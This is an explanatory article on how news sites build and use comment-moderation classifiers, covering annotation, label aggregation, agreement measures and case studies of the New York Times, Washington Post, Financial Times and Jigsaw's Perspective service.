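# Automated moderation and ranking of online comments by quality: whose judgements the classifiers learn

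## How a comment classifier is made and used

A comment classifier is a program that takes the text of a reader's comment and returns a number for some property of it, such as how toxic or how constructive it is. News sites and social platforms use these numbers to reject comments, hold them for a human moderator, or decide which ones readers see first. Developers train the program on comments that people have already judged, rather than writing the scoring rules themselves. These people are called annotators, and their judgement of a comment, such as "toxic", is its label. Training adjusts the program until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. A large language model can score comments from written instructions alone, but its developers still need human labels to check the scores.

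### Why sites automate

News sites use classifiers mostly because of the volume of comments. Böwing and Gildersleve (2024), in *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums*, collected 1.2 million comments on articles that the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* published in two months of 2022, about 205 per article. Readers of *The New York Times* posted 9.6 million comments between October 2007 and August 2013, according to the Center for Media Engagement's *10 things we learned by analyzing 9 million comments*, and the paper had about 13 moderators, most of them part-time.

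Screening on that scale costs money, and many sites closed their comments instead. The BBC's 2017 news report *Google AI polices newspaper comments* lists Popular Science, Motherboard, Reuters, National Public Radio, Bloomberg and The Daily Beast among the outlets that had done so, partly because of the cost and effort of vetting. *Reporting the Community Beat*, by McInnis, Ajmani and colleagues, contrasts such closures with the *Times*, which kept expanding its comments. The newspaper had adopted a model trained on its moderators' past decisions, and Rajadesingan's *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* reports that more of its articles carried comment sections afterwards. In Europe, the Digital Services Act adds legal pressure, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

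Moderators working by hand also miss many abusive comments. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon estimated in *Ex Machina* (2016) that only about 18% of personal attacks on English Wikipedia in 2015 led to a warning or a block within a week. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, once argued that automated moderation must be temporary. Six years later, it published York and McSherry's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026).

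### From a comment to a label

A comment under an article about a road closure might read, "Only an idiot would shut the bridge before the new one opens. My bus now takes an hour." It contains both an insult and first-hand experience, and people will disagree about which matters more.

Building a comment classifier starts with choosing which comments people will judge. Wulczyn and colleagues, whose paper documents each step for a classifier of personal attacks, began with a random sample of about 37,600 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Fewer than 1% were attacks, too few to train on, so they added some 78,000 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. Attacks made up 17% of the added comments, so they were far more common in the finished corpus than on the site.

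The next step is to write the question that annotators will answer. The researchers asked whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment, with separate boxes for attacks on the recipient, attacks on a third party and attacks that the comment only quoted. They tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. The annotators were crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They had to pass a ten-question test devised by the researchers, and could not continue if their accuracy on such questions fell below 70%. The researchers' own idea of an attack therefore influenced the data by determining who could label it.

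At least ten workers then judged each comment. One would not be enough, because even one person's judgements vary. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites an experiment across four language tasks in which individual annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time.

Suppose six of the ten call the bridge comment an attack and four do not. Developers must combine the ten answers into a label for training, a step they call aggregation. Usually they take a majority vote and label the comment "attack", as if all ten had agreed. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that settle disagreements this way. Developers can instead use the fraction who called it an attack, 0.6. Wulczyn and colleagues trained classifiers on both kinds of label, and those trained on fractions were slightly better even at predicting the majority's answer. With fractions,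 their best design scored an attack above a harmless comment in 96.6% of pairs, compared with 95.9% with majority labels.

Training was simple by current standards. The program broke each comment into runs of one to five characters and learned which runs tend to appear in attacks. It used no information about the author or the rest of the thread. The classifier's score for a new comment predicts whether annotators would see an attack, not how bad the attack is, and its exact meaning depends on the training labels. If each label was the fraction of annotators who saw an attack, a score of 0.6 predicts that six in ten would see one in the new comment, whereas with majority-vote labels it means a 60% chance that most of them would.

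### Crowd workers, moderators and readers

Crowd labels record how people outside a site's community answer one specific question. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that they knew little about their 4,053 workers, who might define an attack differently from Wikipedia's community. They leave open "who defines the truth for the property in question".

A site that has employed moderators for years can use their many past decisions as labels. These decisions reflect the newsroom's own rules and time pressure. At the *Times*, moderators rejected 14.5% of all comments but 54% of those containing a word from the Center for Media Engagement's list of profanities, which included "damn" and "hell".

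Labels for good comments are less reliable. At the Dutch news site NU.nl, moderators pin a few "featured" comments above each discussion. Waterschoot (2023), in *Hybrid moderation in the newsroom*, found a median of two per article regardless of thread length, so an unpicked comment may be just as good as a picked one. When four of the site's moderators judged a selection of comments afresh, they did not choose 42% of those the site had originally featured. A language model given only the text predicted the picks worse than a simple rule that chose comments by authors whom moderators had often featured before. Such labels seem to reflect a fair amount of reputation and luck as well as the quality of the writing.

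Readers' votes measure approval among the people who saw a comment and chose to vote. Those votes are also influenced by earlier ones. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) gave randomly chosen new comments on the discussion site Reddit a single upvote or downvote, then checked their scores four days later. One random downvote lowered the final score by 37% on average.

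Readers and editors also prefer different comments, though the size of the difference varies by site. Böwing and Gildersleve compared the comments that *Der Standard*'s staff had pinned with an equal number of the most upvoted ones and found an overlap of about 60%; an earlier study of the *Times* had found 17%. The Austrian figure is probably inflated, since pinning a comment brings it more votes. At the *Times*, comments that combined a reference to the political right with a word such as "dumb" or "hypocrite" drew seven more recommendations than comments with neither. A moderator might well reject the bridge comment because it contains "idiot", while readers who were stuck on the same bus vote it to the top.

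### A personal reaction or a written rule

Annotators can label comments according to their own opinions, as in a survey, or set those opinions aside and apply a single set of rules. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. A company needs prescriptive labelling if it wants a classifier to enforce its policy.

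In their experiment, 60 annotators in three groups of 20 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another decided whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition. Average agreement was 74% in the personal group, 94% in the group with guidelines and 73% in the control group. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when everybody agrees, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. The short definition had no detectable effect, and the people given it fell back on their own views.

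When annotators follow a rulebook, high agreement shows that they applied the rules in the same way, but not that the rules are good or that readers would endorse them. Low agreement means that either the guidelines or the way annotators used them needs fixing. When annotators give their own reactions, high agreement means that the reaction is widely shared, and low agreement may reflect real differences of opinion. But carelessness also lowers agreement, and the figure alone cannot show which is the cause. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset creators never decide which kind of labelling they want, so their datasets neither survey opinion properly nor encode a consistent rule. Both kinds have drawbacks, since a true survey needs dozens or hundreds of annotators per comment, and a rulebook always has gaps that annotators fill with their own judgement.

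### Krippendorff's alpha

The agreement measure that turns up most often in work on comments is Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of paired judgements that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if someone reassigned all the judgements to the comments at random. The score is 1 for full agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when annotators disagree more than chance predicts.

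Suppose two annotators judge ten comments and agree on eight, so observed disagreement is 0.2. If ten of their 20 judgements are "toxic", two judgements drawn at random differ with probability 2 × (10/20) × (10/19), or 0.526, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.526, or about 0.62. If only two of the 20 judgements are "toxic", that probability falls to 2 × (2/20) × (18/19), or 0.189, and alpha falls to about −0.06. In this second case the annotators still agree on eight comments, but they never agree that a comment is toxic.

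Real comment sections resemble the second case, so raw agreement is a poor guide. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes two annotators who looked for personal attacks in 100 Reddit comments and agreed on 96, but their kappa was 0.69. Because of how alpha is calculated, developers can also raise it by adding more abusive comments to the sample, without any change in how often two annotators agree.

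Social scientists commonly ask for an alpha of 0.8 and accept 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Labels for comments often fall short. The Wikipedia crowd workers reached 0.45 and the four NU.nl moderators 0.62.

### What a majority vote removes

For example, five annotators might judge ten comments, two of which use a nickname for a religious group. Annotators D and E know the nickname as an insult, but the other three take it to be harmless.

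| Comments | A, B and C | D and E | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary remarks | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Two threats | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| Two with the nickname | acceptable | toxic | acceptable |

D and E are perfectly consistent and make up 40% of the annotators, yet the final labels are the same as if only A, B and C had voted. The same would happen with a thousand comments containing the nickname, and a classifier trained on them would learn that the word is fine. Majority voting is meant to cancel out occasional mistakes, and it does that well, but it also discards consistent disagreement from a minority of annotators.

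The problem is hard to see from alpha, which is 0.71 for these 50 judgements, respectable by the standards of the field. If the developers dismissed D and E as unreliable, alpha would rise to 1. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, makes the general criticism that projects can reach high agreement by dropping the annotators or labels that diverge.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual annotators' labels with the majority labels of the datasets they had worked on. In one dataset, which labelled texts as positive or negative in tone, the majority labels agreed very poorly with those of about a third of the annotators, more than 450 people. Majority labels represent opinion better for some comments than for others. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), which studied two collections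 of posts labelled for sexism, found that they represent it well where the sexism is plain.

Using the majority label does the most damage on borderline comments. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, and found that 43% of all disagreement was between "hateful" and "offensive". A classifier trained on majority labels was right about 80% of the time on posts where annotators had agreed and 58% where they had not. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because three other annotators might have reversed a two-to-one vote. Training on the fraction of annotators who chose each label, which had brought a small gain on Wikipedia, left the drop just as large. A model with a separate output for each annotator did even worse on the contested posts.

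### Thresholds, rankings and two kinds of error

The simplest way for a site to act on a comment's score is to set a threshold and remove or hold any comment that scores above it. Some acceptable comments will score above the threshold (false positives), and some abusive ones will score below it (false negatives). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite.

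Wulczyn and colleagues set their threshold at 0.425, where missed attacks and wrongly flagged comments are equal in number. If the bridge comment scored 0.5, it would be above that threshold. The classifier caught 63% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.34% of harmless comments. Because most comments are harmless, even that low rate produces many mistakes. Among 100,000 comments with 900 attacks, the classifier would catch about 567 attacks, miss 333 and flag about 337 harmless comments, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

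The best threshold depends on whether wrongly publishing a comment or wrongly holding one is worse for the site, and people with different jobs judge this differently. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, had 863 registered users judge real comments from an American publisher's moderation system, all in categories such as hate speech and personal attacks. The users would have published about two-thirds of the comments. Their choices matched the publish-or-hold decisions of the publisher's AI system more closely than they matched the professional moderators' final rulings.

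Sites can reduce the effect of the choice by having people review some comments. NU.nl filters toxic comments automatically and passes the uncertain ones to moderators. At the *Times*, the score was at first used to order the moderators' queue, so that they could start with the comments least likely to need rejecting. An error in that order makes a commenter wait longer.

When scores are used to filter comments, a wrong score does harm only if it moves a comment across the threshold, so that the comment loses its whole audience or an abusive one gains an audience. When scores are used to rank published comments, every error that changes the order shifts readers from one comment to another, most of all near the top. A ranking can push abuse out of sight without anyone having to decide that it breaks a rule, but a wrong score can also put abuse in first place, which a filter never does. A low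 rank can also amount to removal. At the time of Glenski and Weninger's experiment, Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments by default, while popular posts drew thousands, and most users never change the default order.

The ranking then depends heavily on what the model learned to predict. Böwing and Gildersleve applied 66 different orderings to the discussions at *Der Standard* and looked at which comments appeared in the top ten. Orderings based on a model's predictions changed the mix most. A model trained to predict upvotes moved comments with a varied vocabulary strongly towards the top, although the newspaper's readers slightly favour those with a less varied vocabulary when downvotes are also counted. Comments with a varied vocabulary attract more upvotes and more downvotes, but the model had learned only from upvotes.

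## The New York Times: a model trained on moderators' decisions

Until 2017, moderators at *The New York Times* read almost every comment before publication, a practice called pre-moderation. Digiday's *How The New York Times moderates 12,000 comments a day* reports that the team had 14 people and that new recruits needed a year to become proficient. The newspaper opened only about a tenth of its articles to comments.

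Moderators at The New York Times had accepted or rejected some 16 million comments over a decade. Jigsaw, a technology incubator owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, used these decisions as labels to train a model. The newspaper announced the partnership in September 2016 and launched the system, called Moderator, on 13 June 2017.

### Sorting comments by their chance of rejection

For each new comment, the model estimates the probability that the newspaper's moderators would reject it. According to Rajadesingan, the system then displays the comments as dots in a histogram, grouped by score, and suggests why a comment might be rejected, for instance because it is inflammatory. Moderators read a sample from different parts of the chart and decide what to publish.

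In an example from Nieman Lab's *The New York Times, with a little help from automation* (2017), a moderator checks comments that the model gives a 17% to 20% chance of rejection. If those scores look sensible, the team can approve everything from 0 to 20% at once. This saves a great deal of reading, but if the scores are accurate and a batch of 1,000 comments averages 10%, the team approves about 100 comments that a moderator reading each one would have rejected. Bassey Etim, who ran the moderation desk, said that his team studied the model's mistakes and set up moderation differently for each section of the newspaper. Sections with few rejections could run largely on automatic approval, while others could stay entirely with human moderators. Digital Trends reported at the launch that the system was approving about 20% of comments.

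All the moderators whom McInnis and colleagues interviewed felt that the model had improved their performance and reach, but they also described its errors. One recalled comments that scored 98% with no swear word or other visible reason. Trolls could get a rejected comment through by changing one word and posting it again. Roberts (2017) reports in *New York Times Opens Up Comments With Google-backed AI* that during the trials the model flagged the phrase "life's a bitch" and missed some modern slurs. A model trained on past decisions can be expected to miss the newest slurs, since moderators have not yet ruled on them.

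The moderators' standard also changes over time. They post comments they are unsure about to a shared chat channel and ask colleagues what they think, and the whole team meets monthly to make its judgements consistent again. A model reflects the results of those discussions only if somebody retrains it.

### The newspaper's tastes

Jigsaw also released public classifiers trained only on *Times* comments labelled by the newspaper's moderators. One predicts rejection and the others score particular faults. The table pairs each classifier with the preference it seems to encode, judging by the newspaper's current rules, *The Comments Section*, and by what moderators told Digiday and McInnis and colleagues.

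| Attribute | What it scores | Preference behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to reject | The chance that a moderator would reject the comment | All the newspaper's rules at once |
| Attack on author | Attacks on the writer of the article | Readers may criticise the journalism but not abuse the journalist |
| Attack on commenter | Attacks on another reader | "Snowflake" may describe liberals in general, but not a particular commenter |
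| Incoherent | Text that is hard to understand | Comments should be articulate |
| Inflammatory | Text meant to provoke | Anger is tolerable if it moves the discussion forward |
| Obscene | Obscene or vulgar language | No swearing, even with dashes for letters |
| Spam | Irrelevant commercial content | No advertising |
| Unsubstantial | Trivial comments | An opinion should come with reasons or experience |

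Almost any site would want to remove spam, but the preference for substance is more particular to this newspaper. One moderator told McInnis and colleagues that a reader may simply say that borders should be open, but that a reason or a personal experience makes the comment substantial. Another would let a reader call Donald Trump a liar if the comment also made a real point, but would reject the accusation alone as abuse. The bridge comment would probably score low on "unsubstantial" because it describes an hour-long bus journey, and high on "inflammatory" because it contains the word "idiot".

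Preferring articulate, developed comments also favours people who write easily. In the Center for Media Engagement's analysis, the longest comments were about 8% less likely to be rejected than the shortest. A reader with little time, or one writing in a second language, presumably finds it harder to write an articulate, developed comment than to avoid swearing.

Many of the moderators' rulings depend on context, which makes them hard to learn from a comment's words. The newspaper normally forbids profanity, but moderators allowed the vulgar word that Trump had used about some countries because the newspaper had printed it. They also give readers more freedom to address the author on its blogs than on its news reports. Other rulings are simple. Etim told Digiday that "Orange Menace" and "DemoRats" are always forbidden.

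The New York Times acknowledges that its decisions "are subjective". People still moderate the comments, with technology to help them assess each one. The newspaper says some articles have no comment section because of staffing. Its rules now also exclude misinformation, comments written by AI tools and excessive complaints about moderation.

### More articles, and more from the keenest commenters

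The newspaper planned to raise the share of articles open to comments from 10% to 25% immediately, and to 80% by the end of 2017. Etim told Poynter (2017), an American journalism institute, that the rest would stay closed for good reason. His examples were early reports of a crime, where readers might speculate about who did it, and obituaries of notorious people.

Rajadesingan compared 12 random months between August 2013 and August 2016 with the same months four years later, so that both periods led up to a presidential election. The study left out the months of testing in between. The sample contained 79,824 news articles, of which 19,090 had comment sections, with 3.6 million comments in total.

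Because editors might avoid opening contentious articles to comments, the study separated out 8,850 articles about 11 social issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control. It found them through the newspaper's keywords and used a language model to check that each was really about the issue. It then estimated the share of articles with comment sections, adjusting for factors such as article length, print page and weekend publication.

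The share of articles open to comments rose from 11.9% to 26.9% for contentious social issues and from 8.8% to 24.8% for other articles. Articles on social issues were more likely to be open both before and after the change, although the share rose more for other articles. It rose most in lighter sections such as Crosswords & Games, Real Estate, Automobiles, Movies and Theater.

Rajadesingan suggests that AI helps less with social issues because moderators must check facts and classifiers are weak on subjects such as race and gender. Much of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, since the sections that gained most tended to be those with the fewest comment sections before, and so had the most room to grow. The main political sections, U.S. and World, made roughly average gains.

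These figures are consistent with the claim in *New York Times* (Adams, 2018), a post by a Jigsaw product manager, that the newspaper had tripled the number of articles open to comments, but not with the 80% target. Only 23.9% of the articles in the whole sample had comments. If the two periods contributed equal numbers of articles, the share in the later period could not have exceeded 48%, even if no earlier articles had comment sections.

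The average commenter posted on about 17% more articles a month after the change. The study divided commenters into three groups by their activity over the previous six months. Prolific commenters went from 9.3 articles a month to 11.5, while the changes in the other two groups were too small to distinguish from chance. Prolific commenters remained about 7% of all commenters. The share of infrequent commenters, who had commented on no more than two articles in six months, fell from 59% to 52%, and the share of moderately active commenters rose. This shift would raise the average even if no group became more active.

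The newspaper was also gaining subscribers quickly, and Supreme Court nominations and immigration enforcement were in the news. One of the later months was April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic. The study has no comparison newspaper that went through the same years without adopting AI, so it cannot separate the system's effect from the effects of these changes. The link between the system and the extra comment sections is still fairly convincing, because the newspaper said in advance that it would use the system to provide them. There is no comparable reason to credit the system with the change in who commented.

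### Did the quality of comments hold up?

To measure quality, Rajadesingan drew 5,000 published comments from each of the 24 months and scored them with Jigsaw's public classifiers, adding the general toxicity score from Perspective, Jigsaw's service for many sites. A comment counted as having a fault if its score was above 0.5. Two annotators also judged 200 comments, 100 from each period, to check all the classifiers except the one that predicts rejection.

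| Attribute | Comments above 0.5, before | Comments above 0.5, after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to reject | 27.3% | 26.9% | not checked |
| Attack on author | 7.0% | 7.1% | 0.91, 0.94 |
| Attack on commenter | 19.8% | 20.0% | 0.79, 0.80 |
| Incoherent | 18.7% | 19.9% | 0.77, 0.81 |
| Inflammatory | 30.5% | 29.4% | 0.71, 0.73 |
| Obscene | 3.0% | 2.9% | 0.96, 0.97 |
| Spam | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.99, 0.99 |
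| Unsubstantial | 26.0% | 27.1% | 0.73, 0.76 |
| Toxicity | 1.9% | 2.9% | 0.87, 0.87 |

No share moved by more than 1.2 percentage points, and Rajadesingan concludes that overall quality hardly changed. Differences between sections were larger. Comments in Business Day, which covers business and technology, got worse on nearly every measure, while those in World improved.

The classifiers are poorly suited to detecting small changes. They mislabelled more than a quarter of comments for "inflammatory", and because only 100 comments were checked in each period, the measured accuracy could be off by about nine percentage points either way. Agreement among the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.56.

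Toxicity is the most doubtful result in the table. The share of toxic comments rose by half, though from a very low level. The classifier flagged at most about three comments in a hundred but misclassified about 13 in a hundred, so most of its errors must be comments that the annotators considered toxic and it did not flag. It could therefore have missed a real increase in rudeness.

Using these classifiers is also circular. They learned from the newspaper's past decisions, so a good score means that a comment resembles those its moderators used to accept. If the newspaper was screening comments with the same model or a similar one, the comments it published would tend to score well whatever readers thought of them. The public classifiers may differ from the newspaper's own, which would weaken this objection. But the training data probably include many of the "before" comments, labelled "accepted",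 which would tend to raise the earlier period's scores.

The scores for rejection look too high. Moderators had approved every comment in the sample, yet the classifier gave 27% of them a better than even chance of rejection. If those probabilities were right, moderators would have rejected at least as many comments with such scores as they published, which implies an overall rejection rate of at least 21%. The newspaper's actual rate between 2007 and 2013 was 14.5%. Moderators may reject comments on social issues more often than average, but the gap is a reason not to treat these scores as actual probabilities.

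Two limits of the sample matter as much as the classifiers. Rejected comments were unavailable, so nobody outside the newspaper can tell whether moderators kept quality steady as submissions got worse or received submissions of similar quality. The quality scores also cover only articles on social issues, whereas the largest expansion was in lighter sections. The finding is therefore good evidence that standards did not collapse on difficult subjects, but much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same across the site.

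### Editors' picks and readers' favourites

Besides rejecting comments, the moderators promote a few by giving them a badge and listing them in a separate tab called NYT Picks. A neighbouring tab, Reader Picks, automatically lists the comments that readers recommend most.

*Making the Pick*, by He, Gu and colleagues, examined 615,087 comments from 2019 and compared 19,727 Picks with comments that had no badge but were popular among readers, meaning they had at least ten recommendations or three replies. About 48% of Picks ran to 90 words or more, compared with 31% of the popular comments. Picks were also closer in content to the article, and a smaller share of them had a toxicity score of 0.4 or above (4.7% against 7.8%).

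This agrees with earlier work. Diakopoulos found in 2015 that Picks tend to be relevant to the article and to the conversation. Muddiman and Stroud, who wrote the Center for Media Engagement's report and published a further study in 2017, found that profanity and partisan language attracted readers' recommendations but made a Pick less likely. Böwing and Gildersleve found that journalists at *Der Standard*, like the Times's editors, favoured comments with a positive tone.

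Picks and popular comments still overlap a good deal in style. When He and colleagues trained a classifier on 118 features of language to tell them apart, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comments that contained swearing or words about ethnicity were less likely to be Picks. The result for ethnicity might mean that editors are wary of comments about race, or that such comments are especially popular with readers. It might also be chance, since a few of 118 features would pass the study's test of significance even if none of them mattered.

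A moderator told McInnis and colleagues that the team tries to choose comments that are not already Reader Picks, which would reduce the overlap between editors' and readers' choices even if their tastes were the same. Another moderator remembered always looking first for comments by five or six committed conservatives who wrote well but never got votes from the newspaper's readers. For an article with 500 comments, the team might choose 15 to 25 that cover the range of the conversation. It prefers to add several at once so that the newspaper does not appear to endorse any one opinion.

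Moderators also value knowledge that the article lacks. When the newspaper reported on how people prepared to evacuate during the Californian wildfires, moderators picked out a comment from the director of a historical society in Australia, who described how archivists prepare for the same emergency. Ranking comments by votes cannot reserve a place for a rare kind of experience or an unpopular view.

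### Can a badge teach people to write better?

Defenders of Picks argue that they are meant to differ from readers' tastes, because rewarding the comments the newspaper wants shows people what a good comment looks like, and they may then write more of them. Wang and Diakopoulos tested this in *The Role of New York Times Picks in Comment Quality and Engagement*, using 13.2 million published comments from 2007 to 2015, of which 2.5% were Picks.

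The researchers trained a model to predict whether a comment would become a Pick, and used the predicted probability as its quality score. To check the score, they asked crowd workers to rate 200 comments from 1 to 5, with instructions that described a good comment in terms based on the newspaper's guidelines. Picks averaged 3.8 and other comments 3.1, so people outside the newsroom could recognise its standard when told what it was. The ratings don't show whether they would choose the same comments without those instructions. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.50. The researchers also reported an alpha of 0.77 after discarding the highest and lowest of the five ratings for each comment, which naturally makes the remaining ratings agree more closely.

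The researchers then looked at what people wrote after their first Pick. The median quality score rose from 0.353 for the comment just before the Pick to 0.363 for the comment just after. A random comment from the later group scores higher than a random comment from the earlier group 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. By the sixth comment after the Pick, the improvement had disappeared. Commenters who had written something equally good without receiving a Pick got slightly worse over the same period, which makes the comparison a little more favourable to Picks. New commenters who received a Pick also returned sooner.

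Replies to Picks scored higher than replies to other comments (0.298 against 0.289). Most of the difference seems to come from the quality of the comment being answered, and very little from the badge itself.

The data show only a correlation, and they too leave out rejected comments. The quality score also has a weakness, because the model used a comment's recommendations and replies as well as its text. If a Pick made somebody better known, their next comment might attract more votes and score higher without being any better written. Wang and Diakopoulos still consider Picks a sound strategy, and suggest giving them to newcomers who have never had one. In their figures, though, the improvement after a Pick is small and soon fades. A better defence of Picks is that they help readers, very few of whom will go through 500 comments to find the good ones.

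### The Washington Post and the Financial Times

*The Washington Post*, which received about a million comments a month, built a similar system in the same year. Nine days after the *Times* launch, Poynter (2017) reported that the *Post*'s engineers had trained a model called ModBot on the decisions of the paper's moderators, who were contractors from an outside company. The moderators spent most of their time on borderline comments, since simple rules against profanity and defamation settled the obvious ones.

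When ModBot and a moderator disagreed about a comment, the engineers sent it back to a moderator for review and used the result for further training. This is an efficient way to find careless labels because people spend their time on the doubtful cases, but it cannot find mistakes that the model and the moderators share. If moderators regularly misread some group's way of speaking and the model has learned to do the same, the two agree and nobody reviews those comments again. The newspaper began by screening a fairly small number of comments and hoped eventually to use ModBot to find exceptional ones to feature.

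The *Financial Times* had been closing some comment threads, including some at weekends, because it had too few moderators to keep them all open. Hiring more would have cost too much, and trying to build its own tool took more effort than it was worth. According to *Keeping the conversation clean*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, the newspaper bought a product from the Finnish company Utopia Analytics and had it trained on 200,000 reader comments, about one-eightieth of the number used to train the *New York Times* model. Human moderators then checked every decision, and needed a couple of months to get the results right.

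After six months, the community editor, Lucy Warwick-Ching, said that the tool caught most sexist and racist comments, despite the sophisticated language readers used to disguise them. She added that readers had written in to say the discussion was more civil, few had complained seriously about unfair rejections, and no moderator had lost a job. Moderators were spending more time looking for useful comments and story leads. Her account is encouraging, but it comes from a satisfied customer, appeared in a series that Utopia sponsored, and includes no error rates or comparison of comments before and after.

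The two newspapers also wanted their models to apply different standards of conduct. The *Financial Times* wanted polite, "non-argumentative" discussion that stayed on the subject, partly because it hoped more women and people from minorities would join in. A *Times* moderator told McInnis and colleagues that the aim was to keep a good fight within the rules, as in a boxing ring, and not necessarily to stop it. A heated but well-argued comment could therefore pass at the *Times* and fail at the *Financial Times* even when both models worked as intended.

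## Perspective: one toxicity score for many sites

*The New York Times* could train a model on its own moderators' decisions. Most sites have no comparable set of decisions, and from 2017 many of them used Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, which had also trained the newspaper's model. A site's software sends Perspective the text of a comment and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw (2021) reported that the service was processing 500 million requests a day by February 2021. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026.

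Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* suggests giving commenters feedback on what they write, helping moderators review comments, and letting readers filter out toxic ones. The 2021 announcement reports that 40% of users in a trial with the American newspaper group McClatchy changed their comment after such feedback. It also reports that the gaming platform FACEIT, which used the score to warn or ban players, had 20% fewer toxic messages, and that Cofina, a Portuguese publisher, needed 60% less human moderation on its sports and financial papers.

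These figures come from Jigsaw and its satisfied users, and they are not always consistent. In the same announcement, the community editor of the *Times* credits Perspective with increasing the number of articles open to comments by about a third, but a Jigsaw product manager had reported in 2018 that the number tripled.

### How Jigsaw made the labels

Perspective eventually covered 18 languages and was trained on 38 million records, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of its use in research. Jigsaw did not fully document where those records came from or who labelled them, but it did publish two large collections of labelled comments, which show how it worked.

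One set of comments came from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which had also supplied the comments labelled for personal attacks. Jigsaw's *Research*, a list of its publications and datasets, describes about 160,000 comments that some 5,000 crowd workers rated for toxicity. Wulczyn and colleagues trained a classifier on the similar personal-attack data, and it predicted other people's judgements about as well as three crowd workers pooling their answers.

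The other collection came from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017 and left an open archive of about two million comments. Crowd workers rated 1.8 million of them as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic" (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*). A comment's label is the fraction of its annotators who found it toxic (Sketch Engine, *Toxicity Corpus*). Almost 9,000 people took part, and VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that each comment generally had three to ten annotators. With only three, the label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so one person's judgement can change it by a third.

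### Rude, or likely to make people leave?

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions for annotators let them call a comment toxic even if it met only one of these two conditions.

"Only an idiot would shut the bridge" is rude, but hardly anybody would leave a discussion of roadworks because of it. It is therefore not toxic by the public definition, but an annotator following the instructions could label it toxic. An annotator could also label a comment non-toxic when it is toxic by the public definition. For example, "I see you live at 14 Mill Road" contains no rude word, but it might well frighten another reader away.

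A site that relied on the published definition would therefore have expected Perspective to flag fewer comments than it was trained to flag. Good test results would not have revealed the problem, because annotators usually labelled the test comments under the same instructions. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a high score on a toxicity benchmark shows that the model has learned the annotation scheme, but not that the scheme captures toxicity.

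Perspective also gave scores for insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks, sexually explicit language and "severe toxicity". Jigsaw defined each in a sentence but did not explain how they related to overall toxicity. Many researchers used the main toxicity score instead, including for hate speech and political incivility, which it fits badly.

### Do toxic comments drive people away?

The second half of Jigsaw's definition is a prediction about how people behave. An experiment in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) bears on that prediction. The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what they saw and did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic posts, comments and replies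 from a randomly chosen group, without telling them when the hiding began.

The extension used Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's published data, so its standard for toxicity was close to Perspective's. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, which was 7% of the content.

Hiding toxic comments reduced the treated group's time on Facebook by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, the opposite of what would be expected if toxic comments made people leave. The group also saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. Their own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

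Hartmann and colleagues treat this result as evidence against Jigsaw's premise. It is good evidence that toxic posts hold the average user's attention, but weaker evidence about who leaves a discussion. The experiment measured time spent on whole platforms, and a user can leave a discussion but stay on Facebook. The participants were also heavy users, so they did not include people whom abuse had already driven off these platforms.

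An insult could drive its target away while making other readers read on. Wulczyn and colleagues cite a survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia, in which 54% of people who had experienced harassment on its projects said they took part less in the project where it happened.

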